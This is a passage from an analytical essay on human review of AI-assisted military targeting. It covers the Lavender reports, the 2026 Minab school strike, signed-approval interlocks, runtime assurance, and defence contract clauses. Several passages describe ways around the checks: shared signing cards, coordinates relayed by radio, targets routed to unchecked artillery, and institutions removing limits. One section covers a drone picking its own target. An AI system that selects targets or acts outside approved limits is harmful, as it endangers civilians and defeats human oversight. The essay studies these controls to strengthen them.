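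In a passage carried by Longreads (2024), Abraham wrote that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Abraham reported that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

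If this account is accurate, the check was flawed in what it tested as well as in how brief it was. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the system marked a woman by mistake, but even a ten-minute review of that question would not identify a man with only a loose connection to a militant group.

The army disputed the account in a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, denying that it uses an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" and describing its information systems as tools for analysts. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said analysts had orders to verify independently that each target was acceptable under international law and the army's own restrictions. A few days later, according to UPI (2024), the army defended its use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.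 The previous November, it had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database.

The two sides partly address different questions, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they said happened in practice. A rule requiring independent examination can exist without people following it. The army also denied that the system identifies operatives, but a program that only gathers information about people can still determine whose name an analyst sees first. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who argue that such systems are meant to increase the number of targets.

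Kahn and colleagues give another reason to doubt the 20-second figure. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important human decision was the choice of a threshold, like the officer's choice of 0.8 in the example of the 200 objects. The testimony is still serious evidence because six people with access gave it, but the 20-second figure is one anonymous person's description and should not be treated as a measured average.

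### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Military Times reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show a wall separating the two by 2016, and the school had its own website by the time of the strike.

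The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes an intelligence analyst who flagged the change in a digital tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

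Target vetting, a formal check on the underlying intelligence, is another safeguard, but it is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The Pentagon began an inquiry in March. In October, The Straits Times reported that officials considered it nearly complete but intended to withhold the report until after the November elections, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was still under way. The main public account of its findings therefore comes from Bloomberg's sources, who blamed faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened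 the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians.

Those officials also said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This would be an error of omission, the type that neither aircraft experiment could measure. The staff took the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the intelligence, rather than accepting a false statement from an AI that the building was a naval facility.

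Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both claims can be true even if its customers expected the software to do more than it did. A competent reviewer has to know which checks the system does not perform, and the reported misunderstanding suggests that some staff did not.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state media report that relays CNN, says senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets was outdated. If accurate, this account would point to a different failure, in which the software raised an alarm and people with the authority to stop the strike went ahead. Iranian state media have an obvious interest in this version, so it deserves less weight than the accounts from Bloomberg and the Los Angeles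 Times.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack in Minab and in a second strike, in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the conclusion is not binding. It also does not establish which of the reported failures in review mattered most.

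Reporting on the rest of the campaign gives better evidence of its pace than of how well staff reviewed targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, an average of about 430 a day. Former officials gave O'Connor their informed opinion, rather than a measurement, that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended and that the people behind them may simply have been unable to keep up. Staff can prepare fixed targets years ahead, so they may have had more than a day to review those struck on the first day. At Minab, they had several chances over years of preparation to find the school, and they missed them all.

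### Whether AI leaves more time for checking

Defenders of military AI can cite Minab in their favor. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who maintain the target lists. The compound was probably on a list Central Command had kept for decades, and human reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can process far more information, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike.

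This is a strong argument against treating unaided human judgment as the safe alternative. It is weaker as a defence of the system in use, because Maven can help protect a school only if someone sets it to look for one. Maven was available, but nobody seems to have used it to run that search.

Earlier accidents suggest that human operators can defer to an automated system too little or too much. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn add that the organisation's established practice had favoured the automated settings.

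Defenders also argue that if software takes over collecting and matching data, staff could spend the hours they save on checking. Drinkall reports that proponents expect decision support to lighten the mental load on commanders and let them analyse more information.

Suppose a team has 7,500 working minutes a day, or about 16 people on eight-hour shifts. Without AI, each nomination takes 60 minutes to prepare and 15 minutes to check. AI cuts preparation to 5 minutes. These figures are also illustrative.

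| How the command uses the AI | Nominations a day | Checking time for each |
|---|---|---|
| It does not use AI | 100 | 15 minutes |
| It keeps the number of nominations the same | 100 | 70 minutes |
| It keeps the checking time the same | 375 | 15 minutes |
| It demands 1,000 nominations | 1,000 | 2.5 minutes |

The same software can therefore make review almost five times as long or reduce it to a sixth of its length. How long review takes depends on how many targets the command demands, though the defenders are right about what AI makes possible. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that militaries currently deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The reported order for an overwhelming first assault on Iran fits his description, though it covers only the start of one war.

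### Designing the review screen

A better screen can provide some of what a reviewer lacks. The simplest change is to show the raw evidence, with its date and origin, alongside the recommendation. An officer who sees that the imagery of a target is seven years old has a reason to ask for a new picture. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation-bias research by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations were less reliable. Those that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The language model's sentence of reasons for ranking object 117 first could have that effect, since it gives the officer nothing she can check.

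In a second design, the officer records her own judgement before she sees the system's recommendation. For example, she sees a photograph without a label and types "lorry", and then the screen shows "missile launcher". Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so their results cannot show whether the order helped. The order would also be hard to reproduce in a targeting cell. If the officer knows that the system nominated every picture in her queue as a target, she already knows its recommendation. To hide it, the software would have to mix in objects that it had not nominated, and the officer would spend part of her shift reviewing those.

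Inserting known errors would show how often reviewers catch them. Suppose the software adds 20 false target nominations over a week and an officer catches 6. Her estimated catch rate is 30%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If she caught 60 of 200, the range would narrow to about 24% to 37%. A command could reach 200 tests sooner by pooling results across its reviewers.

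There is some indirect evidence that inserted errors would also keep people alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That finding compares different aids and does not test inserting errors into a good one. The inserted errors must also resemble real ones. An officer can catch a lorry labelled as a launcher by looking at the picture, but to catch a building with an outdated record she has to check other information. The software must remove every false nomination after the test, since an approved one left in the queue could lead to a real strike.

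Rate limits address the pressure to approve many targets quickly. If the software requires at least 15 minutes for each review, ten reviewers on constant duty can approve at most 960 targets a day. At 30 minutes, the limit is 480. A reviewer could still approve a target after a glance and wait out the remaining time, so the limit guarantees only the opportunity to check. It mainly constrains the reviewers' superiors, who could not raise the daily total without adding reviewers or openly changing the rule. They might well want an exception for missiles already in flight or launchers about to fire, but a broad exception would make the limit ineffective.

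After the Minab strike became public, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg. Some targeting experts have suggested a similar automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. Either check could have identified the school if it used information from outside the target database. But staff at Central Command reportedly made the mistake of assuming that the software would raise an alarm, and knowing that such a tool exists gives staff more reason to assume this. The screen would need to show which sources the tool had searched and how recent they were, so that an officer could tell whether it had found no inconsistencies or had never run the search.

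## Limits built into the system that acts

A minimum review time, like any other feature of the review screen, has no effect if an engineer connects the planning software directly to the drones so that targets bypass the screen. One alternative is to put an interlock in the system that acts, at the last point before the strike. The drone, or the mission software that controls it, then rejects any target that arrives without a valid approval.

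A limit built into the weapon stops it from acting on an unreviewed target list. Unlike a refusal or a classifier, the limit does not have to detect from a request whether anyone will review the list.

### A signed target

No published standard for such a system underlies the following design, which combines ordinary security techniques. For object 117 it would work like this:

1. The planning software creates an entry with the object's number, type and coordinates, the time of the last sighting, the source and date of each image, and the version of the model that ranked it.
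2. An officer with authority over that kind of target reviews the entry and signs it with a card that holds a private key, which is a secret number. Software condenses the entry into a short fingerprint, and the card uses the key to turn the fingerprint into a signature.
3. The drone stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. It computes the fingerprint again from the entry it received and tests the signature against it.
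4. The drone checks the expiry time, the permitted area and the no-strike list.
5. The drone logs the result, including any refusal. Each line of the log contains a fingerprint of the previous line, so a later edit or deletion leaves a visible break.

The drone accepts the target only if all of these conditions hold:

V(entry, signature) = 1, t ≤ T, p ∈ A, and d(p, N) ≥ r

V is the signature test, t is the current time, and T is the expiry time. p is the target's position, A is the permitted area, and d(p, N) is the distance from the target to the nearest place on the no-strike list N. The margin r might be 500 metres.

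The officer's approval covers that exact entry. Changing one digit of the coordinates changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. An analyst who wants to move the aim point by ten metres has to get the officer's approval again.

How long an approval lasts should depend on the target. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away after half an hour, so an approval for a vehicle might last a few minutes, while one for a fixed radar site might last a day.

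### What it stops in the 200-object example

| Failure | Does the drone refuse? |
|---|---|
| Planning software forwards every entry above 0.8 | Yes, unless someone has given the software a signing key |
| The strike order arrives at 9:03 and the officer approves at 9:05 | Yes |
| The reviewer leaves her screen under a veto rule | Yes, because silence no longer counts as approval |
| Someone changes the coordinates after approval | Yes |
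| The last sighting is ten hours old | Yes, if the expiry runs from the sighting and not from the signature |
| The officer signs all 200 entries with one click | Only if the card requires a separate action for each |
| The software has labelled a grain lorry a missile launcher, and the officer signs | No |
| Nobody has added a school to the no-strike list | No |

The interlock stops most failures in which someone skips or alters the approval, but not those in which the approval itself is mistaken. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, the 70 wrong ones that reviewers approved would carry valid signatures, and the drones would accept any that passed the other checks.

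Mission software could catch some of those errors by rejecting any target whose newest image is more than, say, 90 days old, if each entry records that image's date. At Minab, where the imagery was reportedly seven years old, this rule would have forced staff to obtain a new image, but someone would still have had to recognise that it showed a school.

The method also needs a component at the end of the process that can block the action. Mass surveillance, the other use that Anthropic wanted to exclude, ends in a report about people and involves no weapon. A database could require a signed authorisation before each search, but that check has no effect once an agency has copied the records elsewhere.

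### Permissive action links

The best-known control of this kind is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these locks after stationing nuclear weapons with NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, the government wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons until there were plans to install the locks.

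In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy decided to buy the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
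- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would give "probably decisive" protection against a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. The equipment could not fully achieve the last aim. That required a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and he recommended research on such a weapon. The most ambitious of his five options would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Some bombs would at first get only a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug.

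War on the Rocks describes American nuclear controls as focused on preventing use before the president has authorised it. A permissive action link does not check whether the president's order is wise or lawful, or which city the missile will hit. Those decisions are left to command authority. A signed target entry is stricter about the target, because it approves an attack on one object rather than the use of a weapon in general.

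The comparison with drones is also imperfect because operators would use the locks far more often. A commander may never need to unlock a nuclear weapon, so a slow and demanding procedure causes little disruption in normal times. A targeting cell that handles hundreds of objects a day would have to go through its lock hundreds of times, and its staff would have a constant incentive to find a quicker way.

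### Runtime assurance

A signature check happens once, before the attack. Aerospace engineers use a related method, runtime assurance, that works continuously. A simple, thoroughly verified controller monitors a complex one that engineers cannot verify to the same standard, and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which an assurance mechanism checks each command from the main controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, against the current state of the aircraft. If the command is safe, the mechanism passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it modifies or replaces the command, staying as close as it can to the original.

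Engineers write each limit as a condition on the system's state x, φ(x) ≥ 0. For a no-strike area with a 500-metre margin, φ(x) would be the drone's distance from the area in metres, minus 500. The mechanism must act before φ reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time. The mechanism therefore has to keep the system within a smaller set of states from which a safe manoeuvre is still possible. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and needs four seconds to turn away may have to start turning 200 metres before it reaches the margin.

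The method has already saved lives. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither page is dated, so the higher figures may be more recent.

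Pilots have to be willing to fly with Auto GCAS, which can take over the controls, so it matters that the system rarely does. Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's combat units, lists as one requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes a newer design that intervenes more gradually. Software installed on a modified F-16 blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre. The weight on the backup runs from 0, where the pilot's command passes through unchanged, to 1, where the backup replaces it. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and geographical area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The researchers intend the system to supervise AI as well, but in these flights it supervised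 a human pilot.

The supervising mechanism doesn't depend on how the main controller works, which is its main attraction for armed forces that use language models. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again each time the main controller changes. A force could therefore replace its model every few months and keep the same geographical limit, although changes to a weapon might still require new tests under Directive 3000.09. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the mechanism doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

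Runtime assurance can enforce only the rules that engineers can write as φ(x). Limits on altitude and distance are easy to write, but a rule that depends on whether "Object 117 is a missile launcher" is hard, because its only input might be the computer-vision label that is in doubt. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that work in this field has mainly dealt with the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions. It proposes also testing high-level commands, including whether they keep the vehicle out of restricted regions. This is closer to what a no-strike rule needs, but someone still has to map the restricted regions correctly.

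Auto GCAS depends on data in the same way. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. Terrain seldom changes, so this map stays accurate longer than a record of military buildings, which can be converted into schools.

### Ways around the checks

A digital signature proves only that someone used a particular key. The officer may not have thought about the target or even been present, since a colleague can sign with a card she left in the reader. Requiring a fingerprint or a PIN for each signature makes it harder to use someone else's card.

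People can also pass a target's coordinates outside the system. If a planner reads the coordinates of object 117 over the radio and a pilot types them into the aircraft's computer, the aircraft does not receive the original entry, with its evidence and expiry. The aircraft could refuse coordinates typed by hand, but then a pilot could not respond when soldiers under fire call for help by voice. It could instead require the pilot to sign a new entry. That would identify a responsible person, but the log would no longer show that a language model had first put the object on the list.

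If a force fits the interlock only to its drones, staff who find the approval too slow can also bypass it by sending the target to a unit with older weapons, such as artillery. A howitzer crew can fire at any coordinates it receives, because nothing in an ordinary shell checks a signature.

A jammed drone can still check the signature, because it can receive the signed entry before launch and verify it with its stored public key. But if the officer learns five minutes after launch that object 117 is a grain lorry and cancels the approval, the drone won't receive the cancellation. If the approval expires after 30 minutes, the drone could still attack for another 25. A shorter expiry reduces that risk but makes more missions fail.

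Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides in Ukraine routinely use software that keeps following a target after jamming cuts the link. An operator has usually chosen the target by then. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes such "last mile" autonomy as action within highly specific limits that people have already set, for when direct control breaks down. Similarly, the 2012 text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 said that if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was not to select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

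Jamming satellite navigation is worse, because a drone that cannot determine its position cannot confirm that it is inside the permitted area. Suppose the drone must pass five independent checks and each wrongly fails 1% of the time. It will reject about 5% of valid targets (1 − 0.99⁵). If jamming raises the failure rate of the position check alone to 30%, it will reject about 33%.

If an interlock blocks a third of valid strikes, commanders will want an override, and in some cases they will be right. If a drifted clock prevents an air-defence weapon from firing at an incoming missile, the weapon has not failed safely, because it has left the missile free to hit. An aircraft about to hit the ground can nearly always pull up, but many military decisions have no such safe default. One compromise is an emergency mode that two officers must unlock together and that leaves a permanent record.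 Unlocking it every day would mean the interlock had stopped working, but the record would at least make the overuse visible.

### Proposed and fielded designs

Two proposals from 2026 come close to the signed target. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a layered system in which commercial models produce structured outputs, not executable commands. Under its "non-self-execution" requirement, a model's output can never directly trigger the use of force. A separate, state-owned authorisation layer requires approval from a designated person or institution, and another layer logs the model, its version, the prompts and the outcome. The argument is conceptual, and Wei and Shu withhold the design's inner workings as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot test whether it would work.

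Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, are more specific about weapons, though their proposal is mostly about commercial AI agents. They would turn a mission plan and the rules of engagement into a signed, machine-readable instrument that staff load into a "legal interlock" before launch. The interlock checks each act locally, without a radio link, and denies an engagement outside the plan or refers it to a named commander. Hardware on the weapon enforces the decision. Certain engagements can require more than one approval. The AI's authority lapses outside a set area or period, and can also be withdrawn if someone changes the model without authorisation.

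Blycha and colleagues have not tested the proposal in the field, and they list empirical validation among the open questions. An interlock like theirs also need not keep a person in charge of each target, because the mission plan can authorise whole classes of target. A drone that obeyed such a plan perfectly could still choose which missile launcher in the eastern valley to attack, which would make it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

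No military AI system fielded in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known to check a signed approval for each target at the weapon itself. Armed forces seldom publish such details, so one may exist. Some weapons in use do start with a human choice. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete an attack by itself once a person has selected the target. The article adds that current weapons often keep a human role because of hardware limitations, and "sometimes just as a software choice". Such a software choice is an interlock only if the drone's users cannot reverse it.

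### Binding an operator and binding an institution

All these mechanisms can restrict an operator, such as the officer at the screen, the drone's pilot or a program connected without permission. None of these operators can strike object 117 without an approval that the drone accepts. The institution that owns the drone can change these limits because it issues the keys and writes the rules. It can give a signing key to the planning software, extend the expiry to a year, remove places from the no-strike list or install a version of the software without the checks.

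Wiesner pointed out the same feature of the nuclear locks in 1962. He wrote that commanders could hold the numbers that opened the locks at any level and, if necessary, release them to the American custodian with the unit in the field, which would restore control as it was before the locks. He saw this as an advantage because it reassured people who feared that a weapon might not work when needed.

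Institutions sometimes reconsider the rules that built-in limits enforce. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. If they drop it, a software update could remove any interlock that enforces it.

In July 2026, a drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Hindustan Times, its operators sent it towards a petrol station without designating a target, and its software most likely selected propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. It missed and hit an apartment building. As far as is known, nobody had bypassed a safeguard, and the force that launched the drone had chosen to send it without a radio link or a designated target.

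Whom a nuclear lock constrained depended on who held the code. When the United States kept the codes for a weapon assigned to an ally's aircraft, the lock constrained the ally's whole air force, including its commanders, and its government. The same lock on an American aircraft's weapon constrained the crew and their superiors up to whoever held the code, but not the president.

A signed target could work the same way if the drone required two signatures, one from outside the armed force. An ally, a court or an inspector could provide the second signature. An AI company could too, but it would have a veto over individual strikes, a more direct form of the power that Emil Michael feared Anthropic might use during an operation. Wei and Shu want the state to control refusal logic and the boundaries of use so that no supplier can have such a veto. Their case is strong because a government, unlike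 a software company, answers to voters and courts for its wars, but their design leaves the state bound only by its own rules.

Armed forces might more easily accept a weaker role for outsiders, in which an inspector receives a copy of the log as it is written. The institution could still change its rules, but it could not hide the change by editing the log later. For example, someone would have to issue software a key before it could sign for targets, and the log would show when it first signed. The log would not prevent the strike, and it helps only if the inspector has the authority to act on it. An AI company with neither a key nor a copy of the log can only ask the armed force to promise to leave the checks in place.

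## What contract terms promise and how they are enforced

An AI company that wants an officer to study each of the 200 objects, or a drone to keep checking for a valid approval, has to get the armed force to agree to it in a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI drew similar red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep a usage policy that prohibits specific uses even when they are lawful, but OpenAI let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes" and cited the laws and policies that it expected to rule out the uses it opposed.

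The choice between prohibiting specific uses and permitting all lawful purposes matters when the company objects to a lawful use. Suppose no law or policy stops planning software from sending an armed drone after every object that scores above 0.8. The Pentagon would breach a contract that prohibits fully autonomous weapons by name if it used the software this way, but it would not breach one that only permits all lawful purposes.

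Contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products, according to Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys commercial software on commercial terms, its rights start with the seller's usage policy, and it often has to pay more for broader rights. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were other transaction agreements, in which the parties can negotiate almost any terms. According to the blogger Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's original agreement had no "all lawful use" clause, and the Pentagon asked for one later.

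### The demand for "any lawful use"

The request comes from a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January. The memorandum set a 180-day deadline, which expired on 8 July, for adding "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. In it, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

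Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads "any lawful use" as covering technical limits as well as contractual ones. On her reading, the Pentagon does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's safety policy. Defense One (2026) takes the phrase to mean that AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general. That position is defensible, since the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it does not account for the possibility that machines make kinds of mistakes that lawmakers did not have in mind.

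Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he told officials to get new models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

On 24 February, Hegseth formally demanded that Anthropic remove all its usage restrictions. According to the Internet Governance Project, his threats included ending the contract and invoking the Defense Production Act. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's compromise wording came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. Outsiders cannot check this because the Pentagon's drafts are not public, but they can look for the same problem in the clauses that OpenAI published.

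The demand has since spread beyond the armed forces. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause requiring contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). Tillipman adds that the draft would bar AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's discretionary policies.

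### OpenAI's weapons clause

In its public summary, OpenAI states its second red line, on autonomous weapons, and its third, on automated decisions, without conditions. The contract wording it published, however, bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human decision-maker's approval under the same rules.

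It is unclear which weapons the condition covers. Directive 3000.09 requires room for human judgment but not a person's approval of each strike. If an autonomous weapon has passed the senior review, the Pentagon can argue that no policy requires human control over its individual attacks and that the clause therefore doesn't apply. The clause would still apply if another law or regulation required human control of a particular weapon. OpenAI has not published a list of such cases.

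The words "independently direct" narrow the clause further. In the score-threshold arrangement, the language model ranks the objects and the planning software gives the drone its coordinates. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the planning software directs the weapon and the model only informs it.

Anthropic's phrase is also problematic because Directive 3000.09 does not define a "fully" autonomous weapon. The table gives Anthropic's two exceptions as the company has described them.

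| Use | Anthropic's named exceptions | OpenAI's published clauses |
|---|---|---|
| An officer studies each of the 200 entries | Allowed | Allowed |
| An officer approves all 200 with one click | Probably allowed, since a person approved them | Allowed, unless some law or policy requires more |
| Software sends a drone after anything above 0.8 | Forbidden, if software and drone together count as the weapon | Forbidden only if law or policy requires human control here, and if ranking counts as directing |
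| A drone picks its own launcher in a valley that an officer chose with the model's help | Unclear, because the model is not part of the weapon | Probably allowed |
| An analyst has the model search purchased records of millions of Americans | Forbidden, if this is mass surveillance | Forbidden since the March additions, if it is "deliberate" monitoring |

The case for OpenAI's form of contract is that elected governments make the rules for war and can correct them, whereas a supplier's list of forbidden weapons may be badly drawn and hard to change in an emergency. OpenAI presented its agreement as part of a necessary collaboration between AI companies and "the democratic process". Repeating a legal duty in a contract can also give the supplier its own legal claim. Tillipman points out that OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches,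 but could claim that the government had broken their contract.

### Whether the cited policies can change

OpenAI anticipated the objection that the government could rewrite the policies. It wrote that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", and that any use must therefore meet those standards even if the laws or policies change. In a passage of his leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, Amodei argued instead that Hegseth can change the policy on human control "unilaterally", so it is not "a real constraint".

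The published wording gives OpenAI some support, but only in a sentence about testing. That sentence requires any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems to go through rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment, and it contains the only dated policy reference, to Directive 3000.09 "(dtd 25 January 2023)". The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" and the opening permission depends on "applicable law", both without dates. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of the laws' usual names and don't exclude later amendments.

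Tillipman finds that the dated reference gives "limited support" to OpenAI's reading, but thinks whether that reading is right depends on wording the company has not published, such as a term adopting the authorities "as in effect on" a given day. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the government from changing the policies.

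OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said that the company had meant "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who are not lawyers but consulted a national security lawyer, calls this a highly non-standard interpretation. The writers also doubt that the later clauses automatically override the opening permission, which would leave the contract contradicting itself if the law changed. That second doubt is reasonable to raise about any contract that grants a broad permission and then limits it.

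Events have since supported Amodei's view on the question of power. In June, Trump ordered the defense secretary to issue a new version of the directive, and neither of them needed a vote in Congress. The Barrier Removal Board might be able to act without a new version, because the directive is not a statute and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" he wanted gone. However, he did not mention the directive in that passage, and it has its own waiver procedure.

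The existing policy, which Hegseth would be changing, does not require a human in the loop before a weapon fires, although Amodei's memo treated it as if it did, according to The Decoder. So even if OpenAI has fixed the 2023 text for the life of its contract, it has kept a testing requirement and a flexible standard of judgment. An officer who wants to approve 200 objects in one click can probably satisfy both.

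### The surveillance clauses

The 28 February wording barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", as consistent with the cited laws. Critics quickly noticed that this left out the location histories and browsing records that companies sell in bulk. Jain said that current law does not prohibit the government from buying them. A buyer might not regard such records as private.

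On 2 March, OpenAI published two additions. The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal information. If Jain is right about current law, the second addition forbids something otherwise lawful, and it is the one place where OpenAI's published terms clearly resemble Anthropic's.

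The adverbs in the limit on domestic surveillance weaken it. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Tillipman objects more precisely that the contract excerpts do not define domestic surveillance, so the parties could disagree about whether the limit covers information on Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. Whether the Pentagon has complied would then depend much more on how it describes the task than on what the model produced.

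For example, an office could buy location records for 2 million phones, 1.9 million of them belonging to Americans, and ask the model who has visited a foreign arms dealer. If the model names 600 Americans and summarizes each one's movements, the office can describe this as a deliberate search for the dealer's foreign contacts that incidentally turned up Americans. Intelligence agencies have long used this argument. An anonymous post in Astral Codex Ten explains that they have kept huge databases of Americans' communications obtained "incidentally", and have reserved the word "collecting" for searching them.

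Tillipman suggests fixing this either by defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or by adopting a procedure with specific rules that apply whenever such an output occurs. In the example, a rule might require the office to log and justify any answer that names an American, whatever the purpose of the search.

Anthropic had tried to address the same gap explicitly in its terms. According to Amodei's memo, the Pentagon offered late in the talks to accept those terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", and Anthropic refused. Amodei is the only public source for this. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* similarly infers from Hegseth's public position that if the Pentagon rejected a ban on mass domestic surveillance because it wanted every lawful use, it must believe that some such surveillance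 is lawful.

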